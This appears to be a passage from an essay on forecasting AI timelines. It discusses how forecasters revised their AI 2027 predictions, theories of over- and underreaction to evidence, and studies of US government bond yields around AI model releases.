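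In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their own scenario predicted. They raised this to about 75% by July 2026 as more data came in. In August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%, with coding uplift well behind the other measures. Part of that lag arose because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when it wrote the scenario. By November, after the METR report, the team thought that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Because this acceleration is so hard to measure, the large swing in three months reflects the measurements as much as AI itself.

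These results don't show how people react to news, because a constant bias could also produce them. To detect overreaction, a researcher would need forecasts of the same benchmark made at several dates before the result was known. Even that would only test forecasts about a year ahead, a range at which economic forecasters tend to revise too little. Forecasts of a date decades away could still move too much, even if short-range forecasts were repeatedly too low.

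The errors may also depend on how strong the evidence was. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An ordinary model release is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, while a measured doubling of the pace of progress is strong evidence. A forecaster could therefore revise too much after the first and too little after the second.

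### Bond yields around model releases

Long-term interest rates might reflect investors' unpublished beliefs about AI timelines. If investors expect AI to make everyone much richer, or think it might kill everyone, they have less reason to save for the future, so real interest rates should rise. Exciting news about AI should therefore push long-term yields up.

Andrews and Farboodi found that average yields on American government bonds dropped by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities around the 30 model releases. The fall usually began in the 10 to 15 trading days before a release, when some outsiders already had access to the model, and yields were still lower about six weeks after it.

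To test whether chance could explain this, they picked random dates within each calendar year 5,000 times and measured the change in yields around those. After they adjusted for testing many bonds at once, the fall within 15 trading days of a release had a p-value of 0.039, so random dates would rarely produce one as large. A second method, which kept the release dates and shifted the yield data in time, gave 0.080. With 30 trading days either side, the values were 0.132 and 0.150. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence that yields fell. It helps that the first version of the paper, which covered only releases from 2023 and 2024, also found falls, and that the result held after 16 release dates in 2025 were added.

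Almost all of the fall in yields occurred around the 17 releases after which the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier. The falls around the other 13 releases were smaller and could be due to chance. This pattern is better evidence of a link between yields and AI news than the release dates alone.

The direction of the change is much harder to explain. In the simplest version of the theory, the average release lowered investors' expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. At 0.05 points each, thirty releases would lower expected growth by 1.5 points, which is most of the usual growth in a rich country. It seems unlikely that investors became that gloomy while AI was improving, so either the effect faded after six weeks or something else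 explains it.

Andrews and Farboodi list several alternatives. Yields could fall while investors expected faster growth if AI gains went mainly to wealthy people who save a lot and buy safe bonds, or if they improved the government's finances and made its debt safer. The type of model may matter too. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) by Björkegren finds that yields fall after releases of closed models, whose weights stay private, and rise after releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. All the companies in the main sample keep their flagship models closed, so the effect of AI news as a whole may be smaller.

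The yields show that investors treat model releases as news about the distant economy and not just about technology companies. They can't show which year investors expect AGI, and the same change in yields could mean that investors expect it sooner or expect it to have a larger effect. The yields also can't show whether investors overreacted. If they did, yields should drift back later, but six weeks is too short to see that, and over several years news about inflation and government borrowing would obscure an effect of a tenth of a point.
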